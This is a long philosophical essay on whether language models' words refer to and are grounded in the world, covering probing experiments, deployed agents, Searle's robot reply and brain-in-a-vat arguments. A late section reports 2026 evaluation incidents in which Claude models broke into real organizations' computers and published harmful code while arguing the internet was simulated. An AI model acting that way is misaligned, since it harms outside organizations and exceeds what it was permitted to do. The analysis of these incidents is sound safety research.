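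Harnad and his opponents differ partly because he asks what words mean to the model itself, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what its states are about and leave its understanding aside. Swampman brings out a deeper disagreement. On his first day he can sort apples from pears and peel one, so by Harnad's standard his word "apple" should already be grounded. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard it is not, though a chatbot's may be. Anyone who finds it obvious that Swampman can think about apples has a reason to prefer Harnad's test, at least for creatures that can handle objects.

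### Using a correspondence

Williams takes the theory that explained why a rat's internal map is about its maze and applies it to language models. On this theory, relations among a system's states must match relations in the world, and the system must use that match. Williams divides the second requirement into two parts.

First, the internal relation must affect what the system does. Shea gives the example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. Someone could match their shades to relations among objects in the brain's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Second, the system's success must depend on how well its internal structure matches the thing it is said to represent. Distances within a frog's brain activity might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to those internal distances, the asteroids have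 nothing to do with how the frog catches flies.

A language model raises a further difficulty, because the text it learned from has its own structure. Writers mention similar colours in similar contexts, so a model's states may match the relations among colours as a by-product of matching patterns in the text, and the model may use only the match with the text.

Williams proposes a way to tell these apart, using cases where the text differs from the world. For example, people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could alter a model's internal states to match either the real capitals or the common word pairings better, and see which change improved its performance more. But for Williams, what counts as good performance depends on the training. A model with pretraining alone should produce likely text, while one trained on feedback should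 also give true answers. His theory therefore also relies on history, and Swampman's brain, which has never had a task, is a problem for it too.

### Colours, places and a game board

Most of the experiments that found world-like structure in text-trained models date from 2021 to 2024 and used models that developers have long since surpassed. Williams describes an early experiment on colour by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues. They gave three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive, and compared the models' activations with CIELAB, a three-coordinate system in which the distance between two colours roughly reflects how different they look to people. Using two methods of comparison, they found a match that was modest but greater than chance would explain.

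Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2022 study in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested GPT-3 by its answers to prompts that paired colour names with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour. Given examples only of reds, GPT-3 could predict codes for blues. It might have memorised such codes from web pages, so the researchers also tested it with rotated versions of the colour space. In a similar test, GPT-3 had to give the position of a single 1 in a grid of 0s. It could do this for directions missing from the examples, and it adapted when the researchers rotated the grid.

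Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for a map and a timeline inside the Llama-2 models. They recorded the activations at the last token of each place or event name, then trained a probe, a small separate program, to predict the place's coordinates or the event's date from those activations alone. In the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, the probe's predictions from fiftieth-layer activations formed a recognisable map of the world, even for places it had not been trained on. Some individual neurons also tracked position or date.

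A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a place, but not that the model uses the information or has even computed it. Goldstein and Levinstein explain this with Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Probes used its activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But in principle, a probe could have extracted the list of moves from the activations and learned to compute the board from it.

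The researchers therefore changed the activations that seemed to encode a square and watched how the network responded. Neel Nanda and colleagues later did the same with a simpler encoding, in which each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view. When they switched a disc from "yours" to "mine", the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. So the network does use something like a board, though perhaps in an untidy way, since other researchers have found that it combines the board with many special-purpose rules.

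Yida Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on geography in 2023, using the models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When they pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming its country. Pushing them closer to the true coordinates helped only a little. Williams regards this as the right sort of experiment but notes two gaps. Both models had only been pretrained, so on his account the researchers should have measured whether the answers were likely rather than true. They also didn't check whether disturbing the patterns of word use would have hurt the models' performance as much.

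A 2024 study by Jack Merullo and colleagues comes closer to showing how a model uses a relation. When a model answered that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, some of its layers added a vector to its internal state. The researchers then added the same vector while the model was processing other countries. This pushed the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

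By 2025 researchers could trace whole sequences of steps in a commercial model. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which researchers traced how the model combined separately stored facts to answer a question. They also found that it activated possible rhymes before writing the line of verse that led to them. The model used many of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and handled the choice of language separately. These shared features make it less plausible that the model's states concern only which English words occur together. They don't settle the matter, because texts in all three languages come from people who live in the same world and write about it in similar ways.

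Even a perfect causal experiment would leave some questions about content open. No probe or intervention could distinguish a model trained on our texts from one trained on Twin Earth's matching texts, whose states an externalist would take to be about XYZ. Researchers also choose the categories they probe for, such as latitude. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may have content that fits no human concept. A probe for latitude could succeed on such a model without revealing what its states are about.

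Experiments on a finished model also cannot show how it came about. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe would find the same map in a network that had the same weights by accident. For a teleosemanticist, the map is evidence of content only because we also know that training produced it.

### Copied weights and lucky weights

*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* questions whether a person could come into existence fully formed. The essay argues that conscious life takes place in a present that lasts a short while, and that a replica made in an instant might be insane. Networks do not raise this worry, because their weights are a finite list of numbers that anyone with the file can copy exactly.

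Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a "Swamp LLM". Engineers usually give a new model random weights before training it. Suppose that, by extraordinary luck, one model's random weights are identical to those of a fully trained model. If the model has 100 billion weights and stores each in 16 bits, the number of possible settings is

$$2^{16 \times 10^{11}} \approx 10^{480{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

and only one of them is right. The lucky model gives the same answers as the trained one, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states are about nothing. No causes connect them to the world, and no selection has given them functions, so there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others mistaken. A brief period of further training would begin to provide one.

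In Coelho Mollo and Millière's second case, a model that has only been pretrained happens to end up with the same weights as a model that has also had feedback. They conclude that the first model has only the content pretraining can supply. So a state in one model might be about uranium while an identical state in the other is not. Søgaard found a similar consequence absurd, but they can accept this one because they separate content from ability.

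An ordinary copy of a trained model differs from the lucky model because its weights come from training. If training had produced different weights, the copy would be different too. Hearts are similar. A person's heart has not itself been through natural selection, but it has its function because it descends from hearts that helped their owners survive. A teleosemanticist can therefore say that every copy of a trained model has the original's content, just as a scanned Nell's words can get their reference from the woman whose brain the engineers scanned. Davidson's essay leaves room for the same answer, because the tree became his replica by coincidence.

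Suppose a laboratory has both the trained file and the lucky one, and a technician deletes one without noting which. No test of the remaining model could reveal which it is, but on this view whether its "Warsaw" is about Warsaw depends on which file survived. Externalists are used to facts of this kind. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, even if nobody can ever tell. Unlike a banknote, though, a model is expected to explain things, and the surviving one will describe Warsaw, draw conclusions from the description and correct its slips equally well whichever file it came from. If understanding consists in such abilities, which file was deleted makes no difference to whether the surviving model understands. If understanding also requires a subject matter that one can be right or wrong about, the lucky model does not understand when it is first switched on, because its words are not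 yet about anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, however, that worked examples in a prompt can give a model's temporary states a function while it runs, without changing its weights. If so, the lucky model could acquire its first contents during its first conversation, without further training.

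## A deployed model linked to data, tools and users

The lucky model and the trained one differ only in their pasts. A deployed model, which is a trained model in use, also has current links to the world. Companies connect models to live data, to software tools that act on computers or robots, and to users who can see some of the things the models write about. If understanding depends on such links, they could supply what a text-only model lacks.

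### How an agent works

An agent, in the current sense, is a language model together with a program, which engineers call the harness, that runs the model repeatedly and carries out the actions it outputs. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In his example, a user wants a diagram in a README file, the document that introduces a software project.

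1. The harness builds a long text, the prompt, from the user's request, some standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the name of the folder the user is working in.
2. Software turns the prompt into tokens, the model outputs new tokens, and software turns those back into text.
3. The text is either a message to the user or a tool call. Here it is a call for a command that displays the README file.
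4. The harness runs the command on the user's computer, adds the contents of the file to the prompt and runs the model again.
5. After more rounds of this kind, a command writes the diagram into the file.
6. The model outputs a message that the diagram is in place. The user objects that it is missing the bike shed, and the loop starts again with this objection at the end of the prompt.

So the file affects the model's output, the output changes the file, and a person who can look at the file corrects the result.

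Robots run a similar loop with cameras and motors. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes how Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot visits thermometers and pressure gauges in industrial buildings and photographs them for a Google model to read. The model zooms in on the photograph, marks points on it and runs code to estimate proportions. It succeeded on 93% of readings this way, and on 86% without the zooming and the code. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a later version that receives continuous video. In one demonstration, a person asks Spot for a snack, the model calls the robot's functions for walking and moving its arm, and Spot fetches some popcorn. The model also uses the video to judge whether each step has worked, so the robot can retry any that failed.

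### Three thermometers

Because the same weights can run in many places at once, deployed models let us build something close to Twin Earth. Suppose three people have identical devices running copies of one model, with random choices switched off so that the same input always gives the same output. The model can read a thermometer attached to the device. (The weather tool in Bolin's example wouldn't work here, because each call to it must include a latitude and longitude.) Each person types "how warm is it here?", each thermometer returns "19", and each copy outputs "it is 19 degrees here".

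Two of the three people, one in Lisbon and one in Osaka, have working thermometers. The third is in Toronto, where it is 8 degrees, and a technician has secretly connected her device to a recording of the Lisbon thermometer's readings from last June.

| User's city | Source of "19" | What "here" refers to | Is the sentence true? | If the city warms by 5 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | live thermometer | Lisbon | yes | the next answer is 24 |
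| Osaka | live thermometer | Osaka | yes | the next answer is 24 |
| Toronto | old recording from Lisbon | Toronto | no | the next answer is still 19 |

The model's "here" refers to the place of the conversation, which the user's location determines. On the standard account, which *Un-considering Contextual Information* (2025) takes from the philosopher David Kaplan, "here" refers to the place where someone utters it. But all three copies might run in one data centre in Ohio, and nobody would take their sentences to be about Ohio. Likewise, a sign printed in Ohio that reads "no swimming here" is about whichever pond someone puts it beside.

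The Toronto run therefore separates two links that coincide in the other cities. The user determines which place the sentence is about, and the thermometer supplies the number. If Toronto warmed to 19 degrees, the sentence would be true by luck, but the next answer would still be 19 after the city cooled.

Suppose the technician removes the user as well, and replays the whole Lisbon conversation to the model in Toronto one night. Lederman and Mahowald hold that a model's output gets its meaning partly from the prompt and the training text. If the replay is like a photocopy of the original conversation, the sentence the model produces is still about Lisbon last June, and is true of that day. If the sentence counts as a fresh statement, no conversation gives it a location, and "here" probably doesn't refer to any place.

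The Lisbon and Osaka copies are internal duplicates whose sentences are about different cities. The example resembles Putnam's but is weaker, because "here" is an indexical. Burge would say that the two copies apply the same content to different places, as Alfred applies one belief to different apples. A fourth copy in Chicago, with a Fahrenheit thermometer, is a better example. If its user and everyone around her measure temperature only in Fahrenheit, "19 degrees" there means about minus 7 Celsius. This meaning depends on the community's usage, as the meaning of "arthritis" does, though an internalist could answer that "degrees" is a kind of indexical too.

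The Toronto copy does not know the temperature, but it does not obviously understand less. If the users ask whether they need a coat, all three copies will give the same advice, which will be good in Lisbon and bad in Toronto. A woman whose wall thermometer has stuck at 19 would make the same mistake, but she would still understand what 19 degrees is. She lacks knowledge, which everyone agrees depends on the world.

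### What data, tools and users add

Unlike a text-only model, a deployed one can refer to particular things that are present, and its output can depend on current facts. It can also change the things it writes about, and users can correct it. Theories of content differ on which of these additions matter.

A text-only model can write about wheelbarrows, but it has no particular wheelbarrow in view, much as Chalmers's pure thinker could not think "that one". A model with a camera can have particular objects in view. Graesser and Xu report a test in which models had to point to listed objects in a photograph of tools. The list included a wheelbarrow, but the photograph did not. The newer Google model did not point to a wheelbarrow, but its predecessor did. If Evans and McDowell are right that a thought of the form "this is my cat" needs a cat, the predecessor's pointing expressed no thought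 about a wheelbarrow, while the newer model's pointing at the scissors might express a thought about the scissors. On theories where only inferences matter, it would make no difference whether the object was present.

Live data matter most to theories that explain content by information. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe two conditions that many such theories share. An internal state must reliably carry information about a thing, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. In Lisbon and Osaka, the state that "19" produces meets both conditions. In Toronto it carries information only about Lisbon last June, so it would be hard to count the state as mistaken about Toronto on a theory with only these two conditions.

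Teleosemanticists can say that the Toronto state has the function of tracking the local temperature and is failing to perform it. The function could come from training that rewarded correct use of tools. Millière and Buckner add that, for some artificial systems, the designers' intentions might supply it. Kripke's account doesn't require live data for names, so "Peano" can still refer to a man who died in 1932.

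Tools give a model something like the language exit rules that Putnam's conversational machine lacked. Codex can go from the word "delete" to deleting a file, and an agent with access to a grocer's website can go from talk of buying apples to ordering them. Brandom's strong inferentialism counts such effects as part of meaning. So does Ned Block's version of the conceptual-role theory, which, Millière and Buckner point out, requires concepts to mediate between sensory input and behaviour. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) defines grounding as what connects an agent's representation of its surroundings to observations, available actions and their effects. Teleosemantics is more demanding, because it holds that an effect bears on content only if training kept the states that produced effects of that kind.

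Users fix the reference of "here", and they can also correct the model. When the user objects about the bike shed, they hold the model's output to a standard that the model did not set. On Greenberg's responsibility view, being answerable to such a standard is central to having a concept. Pretraining corrects a model only against what other people have written, whereas a user standing in front of an elm can correct it by looking at the tree.

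This also brings a deployed model closer to meeting Davidson's requirement that a thinker interact with another creature and with surroundings they share. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) uses a similar idea to stress how different models are from people. People learn language from a community with which they share a world, and all their later talk depends on that. Codex and its user share a folder, which is a very small part of a world, but each can change its contents and respond to the other's changes.

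### The robot reply

Searle considered an early version of the proposal that links to the world would give a program understanding. Some researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could walk about, hammer nails and eat. They thought such a robot, unlike a program that only answers questions, would genuinely understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, this idea, known as the robot reply, is attractive because most of us know what a hamburger is from seeing or eating one, or from having it explained in terms of things we had seen, and a robot might learn in the same way. The encyclopedia treats the reply as in effect an appeal to wide content.

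Searle answers that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes his main point, that a program isn't enough for understanding, by adding causal relations with the outside world. He is right, but people who think understanding is partly a relation to the world never claimed that a program was enough. To refute them, he needs his further claim that these relations add nothing. He supports it by imagining himself in a room inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the robot's camera, and some he passes out move its limbs, but he doesn't know this. He still matches shapes and understands no more Chinese than before, so the camera has only given him more symbols to handle.

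We can also put Searle inside the Lisbon and Osaka devices. In each, he receives a numeral he cannot read, follows the rules, and passes out the Chinese for "it is 19 degrees here". He cannot tell from what he sees that the numeral came from a thermometer, let alone in which city. Yet the users get true sentences about Lisbon and Osaka.

Externalists should expect this, because they think a thinker need not know about the links that determine what his words are about. In Kripke's example, a man refers to Cicero even though he is wrong about where he got the name. So Searle cannot infer that the symbols lack content just because the person handling them does not know what they are connected to.

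Searle can fairly reply that he was asking about understanding, and that a sentence can be true of Lisbon without anyone in the device understanding it. Words on a photocopy refer too. But his ignorance is evidence against understanding only if he is the one who should understand, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some reasons to doubt that he is. If someone asked the robot in Chinese what it saw, it might answer that it saw an old friend, whereas Searle, reached by telephone, would complain that he saw the same four walls. If the robot destroyed much of Tokyo while Searle followed his rules, Searle would not be guilty.

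Jerry Fodor made a different objection in 1980. He agreed that running a program is not enough for having beliefs, but accused Searle of testing one strange causal link, with a man in the middle of it, and concluding that no link would work. He admitted that nobody knew which links were the right ones. But putting a person in the chain does not obviously break it. Hansen and Xu report that Google tested its robot model by sending the model's instructions to a program that moves a real robot, a program that moves a simulated one, or a person who operates the robot remotely. If the model's word "cup" refers to a cup on the table when a program moves the arm, it would be odd if it stopped doing so when a human operator took over. This reasoning does not extend to the simulated robot, because there is no cup in that case.

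Searle also considers a robot that behaves exactly like a person and has a computer brain that simulates every human synapse. He admits that we would naturally credit it with a mind until we learned that a man inside was shuffling symbols. He thinks we would then see it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". Paul and Patricia Churchland answer this kind of argument by saying that no neuron understands English, although the whole brain does, so finding a part that does not understand is no surprise.

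### The model or the whole system

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Max van Duijn and colleagues define an agent of this kind as a model plus a harness, and warn that the larger system may have a capacity that the model lacks. This matters here because the model gets the temperature only through the harness, which reads the thermometer and passes on the number.

*Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (2025) proposes a robot that combines a language model with a separate program that has the positions of the objects in the scene. When someone asks for an object by describing where it is in relation to others, the language model turns the phrase into a formal description, and the program calculates which object fits. The language model lacks the positions and the program cannot handle ordinary speech, so neither could identify the object alone. If anything in the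 robot picks out the object, it is the two parts together.

Searle usually answers such claims by saying that he could memorise the whole system. He could memorise the harness and all the rules, but without the thermometer he would no longer produce true sentences about the temperature in Lisbon, so he would not have taken in the whole system. In 1986 the philosopher Georges Rey combined the systems and robot replies for a related reason, pointing out that an isolated room does not function like a Chinese speaker who senses and acts.

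Asking whether the model understands may also be a mistake. Margaret Boden argued that people, not brains, see bean sprouts and understand English, and that Searle makes a category mistake when he looks for understanding in the robot's "pseudo-brain". On her view, a file of weights would be an even weaker candidate for understanding, since it does nothing until someone runs it.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as part of the system. A good rule is to include the parts that help connect particular words to particular things, but to leave out anyone who already understands the words. This would exclude the user, since a system that included her would understand only because she does. It would also exclude the power station, which keeps the system running but has no special link to the word "degrees". The thermometer and the harness would count. So could a file of notes that the agent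 consults, which van Duijn and colleagues compare to the notebook in Andy Clark and David Chalmers's argument that a person's memory can extend beyond the skull.

Most of the relevant abilities still belong to the model. Its weights explain why an agent can say what 19 degrees feels like or when to bring a coat, and the thermometer would be useless without them. The link to Lisbon's weather, however, belongs to the system. This division fits Mandelkern and Linzen's distinction between whether words refer and whether whoever or whatever produces them refers. The words on the Lisbon screen can refer to Lisbon even if it is unclear what, if anything, is using them to refer to it.

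The division is not always this clear. When the gauge-reading model runs code to measure a needle's position, the code also supplies some of the skill.

### Tokens, fixed weights and thin contact

Van Duijn and colleagues think that agents' experience with tools weakens the premise of the octopus argument, but they add that the feedback mostly reaches the model as text. A sceptic can use this to object that every link passes through tokens, so the model still receives only symbols, however many tools an agent has.

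But people can think about trees even though their contact with trees passes through their nerves. A better version of the objection is that tokens leave too much out. The model receives "19" but nothing of the warmth, the wind or the smell of rain. It would receive the same tokens if a technician had typed them, so it has little information for detecting a false reading. The agents in the 2026 security incidents made the opposite mistake when they took real computers for simulated ones. But a system that is easy to deceive can still be in contact with the world, just as someone who can only read a thermometer through a telescope is still reading it. Harnad's demand for sensors has less force against Spot, whose model receives video, than against Codex.

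Another objection is that nothing an agent encounters changes its weights. The model keeps no memory between the steps of a task, and Bolin explains that Codex sends the whole conversation again at each step. When the conversation grows too long, the system replaces it with a shorter version. If the user starts a new conversation the next day, the model has no record of the remark about the bike shed.

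This shows that the agent does not learn as people do, but someone with severe amnesia can still understand the room she is in. The prompt can even be a better place for knowledge than the weights. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the reversal curse, in which models trained on the sentence "A is B" often cannot infer that B is A. Models could name a celebrity's parent, for example, but not the celebrity when given the parent. When the same facts are in the prompt, models reverse them without difficulty. Information is also stored outside the model, as in the README file, where the diagram will still include the bike shed tomorrow.

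On a teleosemantic view, fixed weights limit how much deployment can contribute to what a model's states are about. States acquire functions through selection only if successes and failures affect which states survive, and in a deployed model that happens only if developers later train it on records of its work. Such training could make an agent's states be about files and thermometers in a way that pretraining did not. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether acting in the world changes a model's internal representations, so this remains a prediction.

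Another worry is that a model's contact with the world, by whatever route, is too limited to ground its words. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) separates three kinds of grounding: through perception and movement, through reliable information, and through taking part in a community where people give one another reasons. It argues that models lack all three and that any grounding their words have comes from people. On this view, models contribute no grounding of their own and weaken what people supply when they make things up.

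That description is reasonable for a text-only model, but it does not fit the Lisbon device. People built the thermometer, but nobody had to read it before the model did, and the answer may tell the user something no one knew. The same is true of a coding agent that runs a test and finds a fault. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also asks whether reference requires a human way of being involved with the world, or whether that is only one way of achieving it.

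The model's contact with the world is still limited. A thermostat has a live link to the temperature and acts on it, yet Searle is surely right that it has no beliefs. So such a link cannot be enough for understanding, and if an agent understands more than a thermostat, that is because of how it processes its input before responding. Van Duijn and colleagues also note that agents lack physical stakes, since an agent cannot hurt itself by getting something wrong.

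Even rich contact with the world can be unreliable. When Google's newest robot model sorted video frames into five stages of progress through a task, it was right 57.4% of the time, where random guessing would average 20%. It was 91.3% accurate at finding critical moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee. If understanding comes in degrees, a robot like this could understand pouring better than it understands its progress in changing a light bulb.

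### How close a model is to a brain in a vat

*Brain in a Vat* (2023) argues instead that language models are no more than Putnam's brains in vats, because developers build them by finding statistical patterns in text. On its reading of Putnam, a brain in a vat could talk fluently but would never grasp what its words meant, because it could not connect them with real objects.

Putnam's argument does not go that far, since he left open that the brains' words refer to features of the computer. The comparison also fails on the history Putnam cared about most. He kept programmers out of his story so that the brains would have no indirect link to trees, whereas a language model has such a link through people who have written about trees.

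In one way, a model fresh from pretraining is worse off than a brain in a vat. The brain has spent its life acting and finding out what happens next, even if only a computer responded, while the model has only predicted existing text. Deployment supplies some of the missing interaction by linking the model to real files and thermometers. The comparison therefore fit 2023 models without tools best, and it fits less well with each link that developers add.

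A closer match for the model is the woman whose brain was moved into a vat last night. Suppose that the technician in Toronto replaces every tool and user with a recording or a simulation. The model's words would keep the reference they got from its training, and most of its output about its present surroundings would be false. The reference of the woman's words would slowly shift, but the model's weights would not change, so its words might go on referring to trees indefinitely unless someone retrained it on data from its new surroundings.

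## Agents that took real computers for simulated ones

In 2026 Anthropic tested the ability of several of its Claude models to attack computer systems. It told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online, and they entered real organizations' computers. This is the reverse of the case in which someone secretly replaces a model's tools and users with recordings.

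### Four incidents

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found three incidents across six runs, and four of those runs affected the same company. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from a January run that its first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

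Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on a public site, and 15 outside computers ran it. The model then got into a security company's database. Early in the run it wrote that if this were the real internet, publishing the code would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then argued that the internet must be simulated, partly because the computers it reached gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

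An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target when the test environment shut the target down. The model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was reaching a sealed copy. It then entered an unrelated organization's system, which it took for a machine set up for other contestants. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

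Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed, and it later entered an outside system that it treated as part of the exercise.

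Only Mythos 5 and the research model took real computers for simulated ones. The two Opus models were instead wrong about which computers they were allowed to attack.

### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the test setup. Its prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, and Anthropic thought this had led them to believe, arguably reasonably, that the systems they found were simulated. In *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, an online discussion of the July report, Tim Hua objected that nobody has a reliable way to determine what a model believes. He asked whether Anthropic had examined the models' internal states, or had edited their reasoning to see whether the attacks would stop.

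By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In the September assessment, which used both of the methods Hua had asked about, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was their own statements. It now thought that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had been reckless.

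### The vat in reverse

A lifelong brain in a vat seems to itself to live among trees, but it has only ever interacted with a computer. Mythos 5 was interacting with other people's machines, but its reasoning treated the situation as an artificial exercise. The model had the links to the world that the brain lacks and mistakenly denied having them.

If Putnam is right, a brain that has always been in a vat cannot think the truth about its situation. Mythos 5 could describe its situation correctly, and briefly did, because it had learned its words for real and simulated networks from people who had dealt with both. When it later called the internet simulated, it was wrong in the same way as the woman who thinks she has hands the morning after surgeons put her brain in a vat.

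Claude models use "the real internet" to mean the actual internet, even though they spend part of their training on mock websites and applications. They learned the phrase from human writing, where it has that meaning, and in training they sometimes described the mock websites as simulated. So what Mythos 5 wrote cannot be defended by comparing it with Nell, whose word "rain", on Chalmers's view, refers to the virtual rain she has always known.

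### What "this server" refers to

Suppose the same model also does the exercise in a properly isolated environment, and the two runs have contained the same text so far. The model is then in the same internal state in both runs, and in each it writes "this server has stopped responding".

On an externalist account, the phrase refers to whichever machine has been responding to the model's commands. In the isolated run, that is the exercise's virtual machine, and in the other, it is a company's server. If the server has crashed and the virtual machine is only slow, the sentence is true in one run and false in the other, although nothing inside the model differs.

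The two machines could be built the same way, since companies often rent virtual machines from cloud providers and the company's server may be virtual too. The important difference is who owns each machine and who depends on it. The model could have known everything about how the server worked and still been wrong about whether it belonged to the exercise.

A descriptivist, who thinks a phrase refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it, can give a different account. Judging by the model's reasoning, the description is something like "the simulated machine that the organisers put here for me to attack". A machine fits that description in the isolated run, but the machine answering the commands in the other run does not, so there the model's words fail to refer. On this account, the model's thought has the same content in both runs, which will appeal to internalists.

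The research model's change of course is hard to describe on this account. When it recognised a real company, it seemed to discover something about the machine it had been attacking. But if its earlier uses of "this machine" had referred to nothing, it had no mistaken belief about that machine to correct. People also often refer to something while misdescribing it. In an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, someone at a party asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The question is about a particular man even if his glass contains water.

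The descriptivist can switch to a less specific description that the company's server fits, such as "the machine that is answering my commands". But the descriptivist then has to drop the claim that the model's words failed to refer to the server, and so agrees with the externalist that they did refer to it.

Whether the two runs have the same content is still disputed. Burge could say they do, since "this" is an indexical, like "here" in the thermometer example. If Evans and McDowell are right about thoughts like "this is my cat", the two runs contain different thoughts.

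Names complicate the Opus 4.7 case. The people who wrote the exercise made up the name of the fictional company, here called Acme, and the model got it from the prompt. On Kripke's account, the model's word "Acme" therefore traced back to the fictional company, while "this website" referred to the real company's site, so the model was wrong to identify the site as Acme's. By contrast, Cappelen and Dever propose that a name refers to the main source of the information a system associates with it. If so, the model's "Acme" could have come to refer to the real company as the model collected more information from it.

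### Reference, belief and evidence

Three questions are separate here: what the models' words referred to, what the models believed, and what their evidence supported. The table gives the externalist's answer to the first. It also lists how each model described the machine, rather than what the model believed, because beliefs are harder to establish.

| Run | What "this server" referred to | How the model described it | What the evidence supported |
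|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | an outside organization's machine | simulated | it was real |
| Imagined isolated run with the same text | a machine in the exercise | simulated | it was real |
| Research model | an outside organization's machine | simulated, and later real | it was probably real |
| Opus 4.7 | an outside organization's machine | real, but part of the exercise | it was real, and nobody had given permission |

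The second row is odd but follows from the set-up. If the text is the same, the evidence is the same, so the model in the isolated run would be right for bad reasons.

To find out what the evidence supported, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results had probably come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated only three results, about 1%, as signs that the systems were real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest. For the period when the research model was checking the internet, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

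This comparison may exaggerate the bias. The copies saw each result without the earlier context, including the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access. A model could reasonably give that assurance some weight. The research model also had some real reasons for doubt, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. But Mythos 5 never tested its assumption systematically, and it even treated the strangers' computers that ran its code as scripted parts of the exercise.

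It is less clear what Mythos 5 believed. Researchers went back to the point where it was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. It then acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as before. When they added a direct statement that the machine was on the public internet, it always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

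For an interpretationist, a belief that the internet was simulated doesn't explain Mythos 5's actions well, because the model acted in much the same way after acknowledging that the internet might be real. Knowing the truth all along doesn't explain them well either, since the model acted differently once it was told the truth. Perhaps it had no settled belief. Anthropic also examined the model's internal states and found signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 steps where its reasoning mentioned a simulation, but the company treats this as weak evidence because its tools can produce false readings.

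The research model is closer to an ordinary case of false belief. It always backed off when researchers inserted into its reasoning a statement that the environment was real, and never did when they inserted one that it was simulated. By contrast, further evidence that its target was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate at which it engaged the target from about 69% to 23%.

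In all these runs, the models' words could refer to the right machines even though the models failed to understand their situation. The models had the concepts they needed, since copies of Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones when they saw the evidence piece by piece. They also had contact with the world. The links that let their words refer to the machines also provided evidence about where they were, but the models still had to draw the right conclusion from it.

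A separate incident suggests that the false assurance about internet access is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people.

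### Worlds an agent cannot tell apart

Anthropic pointed out in July that tests of this kind often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not by itself clear evidence that a model has left the test. In principle, a test could be so realistic that no agent could tell it was a test. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) works out what such a test would require.

They define an agent's interface as the probabilities of every sequence of outcomes it could observe, given every sequence of actions it could take. A world model is a process that produces those outcomes, and very different world models can produce the same interface. A test is indistinguishable from the real world if, for all sequences of actions a and outcomes y,

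$$p_{\text{test}}(y \mid a) = p_{\text{real}}(y \mid a)$$

Their example is a robot with a deck of, say, 13 cards. The robot can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it can see only whether the top card is red or black. A full model of the deck has to track which of 13!, or about 6.2 billion, possible orders the cards are in. But if the robot always shuffles before it has been through the whole deck, the chance that the next card is red depends only on how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle. There are at most 169 combinations. A program that stored just those two numbers and generated colours with the right probabilities could replace the deck, and the robot could never find out, however intelligent it was.

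Probability theory shows why intelligence would not help. An agent that weighs evidence correctly updates its odds as follows:

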